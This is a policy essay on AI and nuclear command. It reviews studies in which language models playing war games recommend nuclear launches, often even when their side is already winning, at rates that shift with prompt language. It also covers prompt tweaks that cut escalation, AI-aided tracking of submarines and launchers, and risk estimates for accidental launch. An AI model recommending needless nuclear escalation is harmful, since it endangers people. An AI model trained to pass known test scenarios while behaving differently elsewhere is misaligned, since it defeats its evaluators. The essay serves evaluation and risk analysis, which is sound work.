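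Touchent was mainly interested in the effect of language. He tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with the armed state losing, level or already winning, and ran each combination 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest effect. When its side was winning, which made a launch unnecessary, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, its launch rate was 93 percent in English and 17 percent in Japanese, but when its side was losing, the rate hardly changed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's side was winning, it launched in 53 percent of English runs and 13 percent of Japanese ones, but in every French and Portuguese run. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

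Touchent also tested the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt by telling Claude Sonnet to do all its analysis in a given language. The scenario again had Claude Sonnet's side winning.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

He concludes that the language of the reasoning drives the effect, and within this table he is right. But with the English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, Claude launched in 40 percent of runs. Telling it to reason in Japanese left that rate roughly unchanged, while telling it to reason in English raised it by 53 points. For anyone considering an LLM as an adviser, such a large effect from an instruction that ought to be harmless is more worrying than the finding in the paper's title.

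Claude raised moral concerns far more often when it reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. That explanation remains a guess, because no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki and an LLM produced the translations. Jensen and colleagues used only English, so their figures may not apply to a system that an official in Beijing or Paris would use.

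### Turning the escalation down

If a few words can make a model more aggressive, other words should make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this in 2025 by rerunning Rivera's game from its neutral start with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
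| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words on how escalation happens | Not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A direct instruction to consider de-escalation had the largest effect, while general knowledge about escalation had little. The instruction also reduced nuclear actions from 0.08 per nation per game to zero. Because the starting rate amounts to only about six nuclear actions across all ten games, the drop to zero is encouraging but not a firm result.

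Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are "premature". They think adoption is inevitable and governments should learn to manage it. They deliberately tested a model with little safety training, reasoning that remedies that work on it should also work on better models. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for the models governments are likely to buy. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, launched in every English run of Touchent's game.

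Lowering the temperature makes a model stick to its most probable answer, so it would not help when that answer is a nuclear strike. It would help with a model such as DeepSeek, since 78 percent of its nuclear answers in the benchmark came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

A lower escalation score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter concede that the game doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, and a model that recommended giving in to every demand would score very well. A president's aide needs to know whether a firm response would prevent a war or start one.

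The results support a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from them. Prompts and settings affect escalation so strongly that a government should treat them as part of the system and test them together with the model. It should also record who may change them, because an instruction that halves escalation is not a reliable safeguard if the next user can delete it.

### What the tests can tell a buyer

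None of these studies can establish whether a model's nuclear advice is good, because the questions have no agreed answers. Jensen and colleagues considered collecting answers from experts but left this for later, partly because experts disagree so sharply that a fair sample would have to be large. Without such a sample, we can't tell whether a nuclear share of 23 percent is reckless or close to what generals would recommend. Payne defends his games as a way of exploring how crises unfold, and *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly argues that AI's most stabilising use is to show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control. That would require knowing where the models resemble human leaders and where they differ. Lamparth's comparison is weak evidence for this because it used older models and included no nuclear options.

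Developers have also replaced most of the models tested in the 2026 studies, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already several months old when Payne published. The old scores don't show whether the newer models are more or less restrained.

These studies do not report any state using an LLM to decide on nuclear weapons or to advise a leader in a nuclear crisis. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, though he expects more use in decision support. Axios also reports that the US military used Claude during its January 2026 raid against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. That is evidence of LLM use in military operations, not in nuclear briefings, but the two uses are close enough that the second is worth preparing for.

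Such tests are still useful to a government buying an LLM for work near nuclear decisions, because they can reveal some failures even when nobody knows the right answer. Advice should not change when the options are reordered or the same question is repeated. A buyer could require the supplier to report how often such changes switch a recommendation between nuclear and non-nuclear action, and could reject a system that exceeds a set limit. The effects of changing the language or the deadline take more judgement to assess, since a real deadline can be a good reason to act differently.

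Detecting a model's rare recommendations takes many runs. If a model recommends a nuclear strike 2 percent of the time, a tester who runs the prompt five times has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. The tester needs about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Software is easy to run that many times, so this is one of the few parts of nuclear command where testers can observe rare failures directly instead of estimating them.

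The buyer should test the system that officers will actually use, with its prompts, documents and tools, because Jensen and colleagues warn that it may behave differently from the model alone. The test scenarios should also be secret. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios are public, so a supplier could train a model to give restrained answers to those 151 situations without changing how it responds to others.

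A system could pass these tests and still be unsafe. Gemini gave the most consistent escalation answers in the benchmark but also recommended nuclear use most often. The tests are therefore better for ruling out systems than for approving them, and they work best as one part of a government's checks before it accepts any system.

These simulations also leave out the officer who receives the advice and may trust it too much or too little. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes open-ended war games in which people play alongside or against LLM characters, to study how humans and AI work together in intelligence. In a nuclear version, researchers could give only some teams an LLM adviser and compare how far each team escalates.

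## AI and the survival of nuclear forces

Even a state that keeps AI entirely out of its own nuclear command could feel pressure to launch sooner, because a rival's AI is getting better at finding its weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces. Horowitz and colleagues cite Schelling's rule that the balance is stable only if neither side could disarm the other by attacking first. As long as both sides believe that neither could, neither gains by firing first, and an officer who sees an alarm has time to check it.

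States protect their nuclear forces in different ways. The United States has silos, bombers and submarines, Britain has only submarines, and Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) says concealment has kept strategic missiles safe so far, but notes that the US Navy has worried for decades that an enemy might learn to find its submarines.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the links that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles that survive. AI could help with each, and most of the systems involved belong to navies, intelligence agencies and cyber units rather than to NC3.

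### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent, and on average two launchers escape. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, the attacker would need about a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one. It must also destroy the launchers it finds. If it has a 90 percent chance of finding each launcher and a 90 percent chance of destroying each one it finds, its chance of destroying all 20 is about 1.5 percent.

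Two complications favour the attacker. First, the searches may not be independent, since the attacker uses the same software and satellites to look for every launcher. In the extreme case, it has a 90 percent chance of finding all 20 and a 10 percent chance of finding none, which makes success much more likely but failure far worse. Second, missile defence could intercept missiles from a few surviving launchers. If it could reliably stop whatever two launchers fired, the chance of success in the original example would rise from 12 to about 68 percent. Missile defence would help much less against submarines, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's figure.

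The result is also very sensitive to the detection rate. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance of finding all 20 is 82 percent. An attacker can't rehearse against an enemy's whole force on full alert, so its planners couldn't be sure what rate they would achieve. That uncertainty should deter them, but the defender shares it and can't rule out the higher rate.

Public evidence covers only part of each threat.

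| Threat | Observed or measured | Theory or forecast | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking submarines | The US Navy tracked some Soviet submarines; radar can detect wakes in some conditions | Continuous surveillance of whole oceans | Current detection ranges and patrol areas |
| Tracking mobile launchers | Software can recognise vehicles in images | Following an entire force through a crisis | How often trackers lose a launcher |
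| Conventional strikes | Missiles and drones have hit bases, bombers and radars | A conventional strike that disarms a nuclear power | Most war plans and target lists |
| Attacks on command networks | AI can find flaws in ordinary software | Blocking every route for a launch order | Network layouts and known weaknesses |

### Finding submarines

AI could make submarines easier to find by combining large amounts of data from sonar, magnetic sensors that pick up a steel hull, satellite radar, intercepted signals and underwater drones, and detecting faint patterns that human analysts would miss. In ChinaTalk's interview, McGuire says he is "profoundly worried" and argues that AI needs much less signal to pick a vessel hundreds of feet long out of the noise. He says planners can't count on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think the oceans will become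 transparent soon.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a more detailed scenario for tracking submarines. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface under certain conditions. In clear weather, satellites with lasers would look for submarines up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. Pimpale thinks cost has been a bigger obstacle to such a system than physics, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

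Pimpale's own figures make the tenfold cut look optimistic. At the two launch companies he examines, production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending, and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. He replies, in effect, that production includes a lot of engineering work and that the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing. That may be true, but it is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown such savings in manufacturing.

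*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) makes the best technical counterargument. Submarines are now so quiet that nuclear-powered ones occasionally collide because neither crew detects the other. Better algorithms can't fully make up for this, because any detector sensitive enough to catch a faint submarine also raises more false alarms. Defenders can cause more false alarms by jamming sensors and playing decoy sounds. After detecting a submarine, an attacker must still identify and follow it, and can lose it at any stage.

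The size of the ocean makes false alarms a serious problem. American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres. If an attacker divided 40 million square kilometres into cells of ten square kilometres each and wrongly reported a submarine in one cell out of 10,000, each sweep would produce 400 false contacts, perhaps alongside ten real submarines. AI that cut false alarms a hundredfold would leave only four, but it could do so only if the sensors record enough to distinguish a submarine from a whale or a wave. McGuire and Stefanick disagree mainly about whether they do, and the data that might settle the question are secret.

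Winter-Levy adds that seawater is almost opaque to electromagnetic waves, including radar and light. Some colours of light travel further through it than radar does, so this does not rule out Pimpale's lasers, but he gives no measured detection rate for them.

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable for "the next 20 years and beyond". His argument is strongest for the United States. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and their bases are close to US allies, so they operate in bastions, home waters guarded by aircraft, ships, mines and sensors. He expects new sensors and drones to help the defender more than the attacker, because they are easier to install and maintain near home. Attack submarines, the main hunters of missile submarines, have also become scarcer. The US Navy had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and only 50 in service in 2022.

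History is less reassuring about the transition. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Winter-Levy says this tracking never came close to allowing a disarming strike. But the episode shows that a defender can be slow to adapt and may not learn of its weakness until years later.

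### Finding missiles on trucks

Mobile launchers are a more natural target for AI. Intelligence agencies have more satellite images than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software. The main benefit would be speed. If a launcher can drive at speed *v*, then after time *t* it could be anywhere within an area of up to

π(*vt*)².

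A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 62,000 square kilometres if analysts take three hours to find it in an image and a missile takes another half hour to arrive. Software that found it immediately would cut the area to about 1,260 square kilometres. Pimpale gives a flight time of about ten minutes for a missile fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away, which would cut the area further, to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would shrink all three areas. But AI can't eliminate the flight time, so the attacker still needs either a weapon that can correct its aim on the way or enough warheads to cover the area.

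The formula also shows why simple countermeasures work, since doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area. Defenders can also hang nets over roads, hide in tunnels, build decoys and, in a war, shoot down satellites. Moving at night or under cloud would be less useful, because satellite radar works in both.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that the survival of China's DF-31 missiles was not guaranteed because the US arsenal was so large, but doubted that a proposed American radar system could track their launchers continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. Satellites and software have improved since then, so the paper is better evidence that simple deception is useful than of how likely mobile missiles are to survive today. Tracking launchers is more plausible than tracking submarines, but it would not be enough to disarm a state that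 also has submarines at sea.

### Conventional weapons and nuclear targets

Conventional attacks on nuclear forces have already happened. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 India fired AI-guided BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. One strike targeted an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In 2024 and 2025, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers.

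These attacks are good evidence that conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces and their sensors, though neither conflict led to nuclear use. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because the detail about BrahMos guidance comes from a Pakistani institute and nobody has published a comparison of how the weapons would have performed without AI. Radars, air bases and parked bombers are also much easier to find than a submarine.

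Governments nonetheless take such attacks seriously enough to mention them in their nuclear doctrines. In 2018 the United States said it would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Russia's doctrine of November 2024 covers aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear-armed backer. Such statements are partly meant to deter, so they don't show what either government would do.

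### Hacking the command network

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. Lawfare points out that warheads are difficult to hack because they and their missiles can run on technology that 1950s engineers would have recognised. Warning and communications systems depend much more on modern computers.

AI is good at finding software flaws, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration. But he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, and expects attacks that confuse operators, delay them or make them doubt their data.

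Official evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, mock networks built for attack practice. The scores measure skill against networks that give the attacker a way in. Testers provide a connection and a target with known flaws, and they can let a model try repeatedly. A nuclear command network may have no internet connection and may run unusual or very old software, and its guards would treat an intrusion as a possible prelude to war. Success on a range is therefore stronger evidence of danger to suppliers and to satellites that also serve conventional forces than to an isolated launch network.

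An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, Winter-Levy notes, because that could look like the start of a first strike. It would have to test on a copy, which would be only as accurate as its intelligence about the network. It would then have to block every route that could carry the launch order. If it had an 80 percent chance of blocking each of five independent routes, it would block all five only about a third of the time. Even then, a British submarine captain could open the letter of last resort. But a delay of a few minutes might still help an attacker that was striking launchers at the same time.

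But isolation doesn't guarantee safety. In November 1979, NORAD's test software reached the live warning display with no hacker involved, and software updates or maintenance equipment could carry hostile code into an isolated network. Defenders can use AI to search for flaws, as attackers can. Whether AI use by both sides leaves today's networks safer or more exposed is classified, and governments may not know either.

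An intrusion could be dangerous even if it did no damage. Su and colleagues describe talks between American and Chinese experts on cyber espionage in command networks and on third parties who might stage an attack to provoke a conflict. A government that found foreign code in its warning system during a crisis would have little time to work out who had put it there and whether it was meant to spy or to disable the system.

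### How fear changes a state's posture

The attacker in the first example has a 90 percent chance of finding each launcher but only a 12 percent chance of finding all 20, so it would probably not dare to strike. If the defender believes it needs five surviving launchers to deter an attack, it can safely wait as long as the enemy would find only half of them. At 90 percent, however, it can expect only two to survive. Its leaders could therefore feel dangerously exposed even though no sensible attacker would strike.

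They could respond in several ways. They could build more silos or harden the existing ones, which is slow and expensive but doesn't require faster decisions. They could move launchers out of their garrisons, which makes them harder to hit but also harder to guard, and may lead a rival to think they are preparing to fire. They could let junior commanders launch if contact with the capital is lost, or build a system like Perimeter. Or they could plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land, which would protect the missiles but make a false alarm far more dangerous. A rival that noticed any of the last three might bring its own forces closer to launch, and each side would then have more reason to fear the other.

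These effects do not depend on the detection technology working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the "mere impression" that an adversary could locate nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. Horowitz and colleagues likewise thought it more likely that others would believe AI improved attacks on nuclear forces than that AI would actually improve them. They expected the states most worried about their second-strike capability to accept the riskiest automation.

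A state can't easily reassure a rival, because it can't prove that it lacks a secret tracking system, and revealing what its sensors can do would help the rival evade them. Vaddi also points out that the United States wants its rivals to have secure second-strike forces in peacetime but would want to be able to find those forces in a nuclear war, so it would be reluctant to give up tracking technology.

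There is reasonable evidence that this fear exists. According to a 2026 workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research, at the US weapons laboratory in Livermore, Russia and China still appear to consider themselves vulnerable to a US nuclear first strike. This is an American reading, but it fits the 2018 Tsinghua University report, which described growing worry in both countries about technology for tracking mobile launchers. American analysts worry too. A 2024 paper from the same centre cited advances in submarine detection, including AI, as a reason to put US missiles on road-mobile launchers. Vaddi thinks even a 10 percent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces.

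The evidence that AI has changed any country's nuclear posture is weaker. China's arms control white paper of November 2025, which Saalman quotes, lists early warning, "rapid response" and survivability among its aims while repeating China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. US officials have cited China's new silos as a sign that it may be moving towards launch on warning. But silos can also help forces survive an attack, and US missile defences and precise conventional weapons give China reasons to make these changes whether or not AI improves. Su and colleagues say that AI has not yet been directly associated with these efforts.

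Fear does not have to lead to launch on warning either. The Tsinghua report suggested that a country could offset AI by strengthening its silos. Pimpale objects that an AI leader could eventually build weapons more cheaply than its rival could build silos, but this depends on the uncertain cost savings he forecasts. For now, hardening, decoys and keeping submarines at sea longer are safer responses to an uncertain threat than a faster launch procedure.

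### Beyond a rule for NC3

A rule that governed only AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would miss nearly all the ways AI could threaten the survival of nuclear forces. A navy could fill a rival's submarine bastion with autonomous drones, and an intelligence agency could track every truck on the rival's roads, while both governments kept their promise of human control over nuclear use. The added danger would be that officers in the rival's command system had less time to decide, even if they used no AI. The rule would also not bind Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and therefore no NC3, although its drones have hit Russian nuclear bombers and warning radars.

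A broader rule would have to cover what a system can threaten, whichever organisation owns it. Before buying an ocean-surveillance network, for instance, a government could assess whether a rival would see it as a threat to the rival's second-strike forces. The same applies to operations. Stefanick quotes a study of China's missile submarines which suggests that the United States might limit the hunt for them in a conventional war, because attacks on other Chinese submarines could accidentally threaten them. Besides technical tests of sensors and software, such decisions would require evidence of what the rival believes, since a rival may react to a capability that doesn't work. Much of that evidence comes from statements by officials who have reasons to exaggerate.

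## Estimating the probability of an accidental launch

A promise of human control doesn't limit how likely an accidental launch may be. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states agree that AI must not raise the risk of nuclear war, and back this goal with a numerical limit, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. Each state could use any mix of software and people, provided that its calculated risk stayed below the limit. Saltini and Pan would keep the existing promises but stop relying on them, since they write that without a threshold such promises offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

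A state can meet the goal but exceed the ceiling, or the reverse. If its present system had a one in 1,000 chance of an accidental launch each year and AI halved it, the state would meet the goal, but the remaining risk would be 5,000 times the ceiling. If the present chance were one in a billion, AI could raise it fiftyfold and the state would miss the goal while staying under the ceiling. Saltini and Pan also don't specify whether the ceiling applies to each state or to all of them together. If it applied separately to each of the nine nuclear-armed states, their combined annual risk could come close to one in a million.

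### How reactor regulators came to use numbers

Saltini and Pan take their model from civil nuclear power. In the 1950s and 1960s, US regulators had too little experience to estimate how often reactors would fail, so they listed the accidents they could foresee, made pessimistic assumptions about each and required several layers of protection. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that this approach did not directly address how safe was safe enough. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a numerical criterion that linked the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release.

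Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and OR where any one is enough. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, which lets them estimate the rate of an accident they have never seen.

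The first full assessment of reactor accident risk was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Critics attacked the study's incomplete data, flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. Later that year, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified key weaknesses behind that accident, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* points out, and its reputation recovered.

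The accident also pushed the NRC to adopt numerical goals. In 1983 it began a two-year trial of several, including one to keep core melts below one per 10,000 years of reactor operation. It dropped that figure from its final policy in 1986 but kept two health objectives. One was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt accidental death for people living near a plant.

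By 1986 the NRC had only proposed a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million reactor-years "for further staff examination", according to the NRC history. Its staff later concluded that they could not develop the benchmark as proposed (NRC 1998). Saltini and Pan therefore overstate its status when they say the NRC had defined it by 1986. The Commission's policy is also that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so a hard ceiling of one in 10 million would be lower and more binding than the precedent.

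It would also be harder to demonstrate. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee thought it would be difficult to show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than one per 10,000 reactor-years, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The committee therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases after a core melt, so that safety would not depend on prevention alone. Nuclear command has no real equivalent of a containment building, because nobody can recall a launched missile.

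### Illustration 1: the same alarm in calm and in crisis

The formula given earlier for the chance that a missile alarm is genuine is a version of Bayes' theorem. It starts from the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded, and can also be written with odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before it × (*h* / *f*),

where *h* is again the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that *h* is 99 percent and *f* is 0.1 percent. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. On an ordinary day, with a prior of one in 100,000, the alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. In a crisis, with a prior of one in 1,000, it has about a 50 percent chance.

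The sensor and its software are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior. Nobody can measure the prior on a test range because it depends on what intelligence agencies and leaders think the adversary is about to do. An AI summary that exaggerated an adversary's hostility could therefore make later alarms look more credible without any change to the warning system.

This is a practical concern. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and could report high confidence in an attack when any two agreed. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could be enough to produce a high-confidence report. With the figures above, half of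 these reports would be false.

If better software cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, a crisis alarm would have about a 91 percent chance of being genuine. A leader who launched on it would still have about a 9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### Illustration 2: three barriers

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins when an AI system hallucinates threat data. Redundant systems might correct the data, or operators might check the original readings. If both fail, the system passes the threat on and someone prepares strike options in response. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the warning software produces a convincing false track once every two years. Redundant systems fail to correct it one time in 100, operators fail to catch it one time in 50, and the leader orders a launch one time in 100. The risk is then

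0.5 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 a year.

This risk is ten times the proposed ceiling. But if the system launched without consulting the operators or the leader, the risk would be one in 200 a year, or 5,000 times higher. Calling human control "an illusion of safety" is therefore too harsh, because people in the loop may provide a great deal of protection even if nobody has measured it.

Multiplying these figures is valid only if each is the chance that a barrier fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If the redundant systems and the operators rely on the same fused picture, an error in it could defeat both. If they fail together one time in 100 instead of one time in 5,000, the risk becomes 50 times higher, at one in 20,000 a year, although each barrier might perform as well as before when tested by itself.

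The operators' figure is also optimistic compared with experiments on automation bias, in which people followed wrong advice 8 to 65 percent of the time. Using those rates would multiply the original result by 4 to 33.

A crisis could weaken every barrier at once. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia require two types of sensor to agree in calm periods but accept one in a crisis. Suppose a crisis comes once in 50 years and lasts 20 days, with no working redundancy, and that operators fail to recognize one false track in five as false and the leader launches one time in ten. Those 20 days would add about 11 in a million to the average yearly risk, far more than all the calm periods combined.

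### Illustration 3: 66 years without a launch

No state is known to have launched a nuclear weapon by accident or on a false warning in the 66 years since the radar at Thule mistook the moon for missiles in 1960. If such launches happened at random with a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years would be

e^(−*rt*).

If accidental launches occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), which falls to 5 percent when *rt* is about 3. Sixty-six years without an accidental launch therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 4.5 percent a year. The record is compatible with an average of one accidental launch every 50 years or one every 10 million years. Showing by observation alone that the rate is below one in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years without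 an accidental launch.

The best argument for breaking the problem into parts is that each part can be tested with far fewer trials. About 300 trials without a failure would show that redundant systems miss fewer than one false track in 100, and about 150 would show that operators miss fewer than one in 50. But these separate tests can't show that the two barriers fail independently. Showing that they fail together less than one time in 5,000 would take about 15,000 trials of both together without a joint failure.

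The chance that a leader would launch in response to a false warning is much harder to estimate. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false warning. It happened in 1995, when Russia's warning system registered a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible Trident missile from a submarine. For failures that have never happened, the researchers use a standard method that starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With one false warning and no launch, this method gives an average failure rate of one in three. About 98 leaders would have to face a convincing false alarm without launching before the average fell to one in 100, the figure in the second illustration.

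### Published estimates

Few people have tried to quantify the risk. RAND, a US research institute, found no sign that the United States consistently used any method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) maps the ways such a war could begin but does not estimate its probability, because that would have required more detailed analysis than one paper could provide.

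The 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues estimates the probability of a war between the United States and Russia caused by a false warning. Its fault tree has three starting points: an ordinary false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a lesser alarm that officers can't resolve in time during a crisis, and a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like the start of a missile strike. Any of these leads to war only if officers pass it to the leadership and a leader decides to launch. The alarm rates come from US records for 1977 to 1983. The model's most likely rate for serious US-Russian crises is one every 50 years, which amounts to counting only the Cuban missile crisis.

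Because most of the inputs were uncertain, the researchers gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values. In the main version, leaders might launch in response to a false alarm even when relations are calm, while in a second version they would do so only in a crisis.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) instead reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated, among other things, the chance that by 2030 a state would detonate a nuclear weapon because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. The table spreads the answers over five years to compare them with the ceiling.

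| Estimate | Median | Spread | Median per year, compared with 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible in calm or crisis | 0.9% a year | 0.02–7% (90% interval) | 90,000 times higher |
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% a year | 0.001–5% (90% interval) | 30,000 times higher |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 1.3% by 2030 | 0.1–10% (middle half of answers) | 26,000 times higher |
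| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 0.1% by 2030 | 0.01–0.5% (middle half of answers) | 2,000 times higher |

Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.001 percent a year, is 100 times the ceiling. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the nuclear powers would already be breaching it, with or without AI. But the estimates may be wrong by a large factor, since the 90 percent interval in the main version of the model spans a 350-fold range.

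The researchers thought their rates for crises and nuclear terrorism were probably too high, but their model also left out many possible ways to fail, which could make its estimates too low. It treated Russian warning systems as equivalent to American ones and used alarm rates that were already 30 years old. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

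Martin Hellman had earlier estimated the chance that US-Russian deterrence fails for any reason at about 1 percent a year, which is close to the median of the main version. This agreement supports the estimates less than it seems to, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and because his figure, unlike theirs, includes deliberate war.

The survey also asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, whatever the cause. The median was 5 percent among experts, 1 percent among superforecasters and 10 percent among 401 members of the public. The experts disagreed widely, with half answering between 1 and 18.5 percent. In a separate pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats such disagreement as a rough guide to the uncertainty of the forecasts.

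Nobody can yet check whether either group can forecast nuclear war accurately. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers soon became known, and nuclear war doesn't provide that feedback. In a 2005 survey, 79 experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that was the more likely outcome even if the forecast was right. Williams and colleagues also dropped at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because it contradicted the participant's other forecasts or written reasons, although the dropped answers made up fewer than 5 percent of the forecasts analysed. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe.

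The median survey participant would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe if they had learned that missile submarines had become easier to detect. This is only weak evidence against the argument that better detection would push states towards faster launches, because the survey recorded opinions about a broad outcome and participants may have assumed that enough submarines would survive anyway.

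### What the calculation can miss

A tree contains only the failures that somebody thought to include. In 1979, test software leaked into the live warning display, a failure that few analysts would have included a year earlier. When the calculated risk is very low, such omissions can add more risk than everything in the tree. Suppose the calculated risk is one in 10 million a year, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the assessment omits a fault that would cause a launch once in 1,000 years. That possibility adds a risk of one in a million a year, ten times the calculated total.

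Attacks are harder to model than equipment failures because attackers choose their timing and targets. They can wait for a crisis and then feed false data to several sensors at once. Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, but acknowledged that this might be false. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It could still set goals for ordinary accidents and deal with sabotage separately. Excluding sabotage from an estimate for nuclear command would leave out a large part of the problem, because deception has to be expected in the situations where a false alarm is most dangerous.

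Dependence between barriers is also hard to find in a large network. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* counts more than 200 components in US NC3, or nearly 20,000 pairs that might share a weakness. AI could add shared weaknesses that no wiring diagram shows, for example if two supposedly separate classifiers learned from the same simulated attacks.

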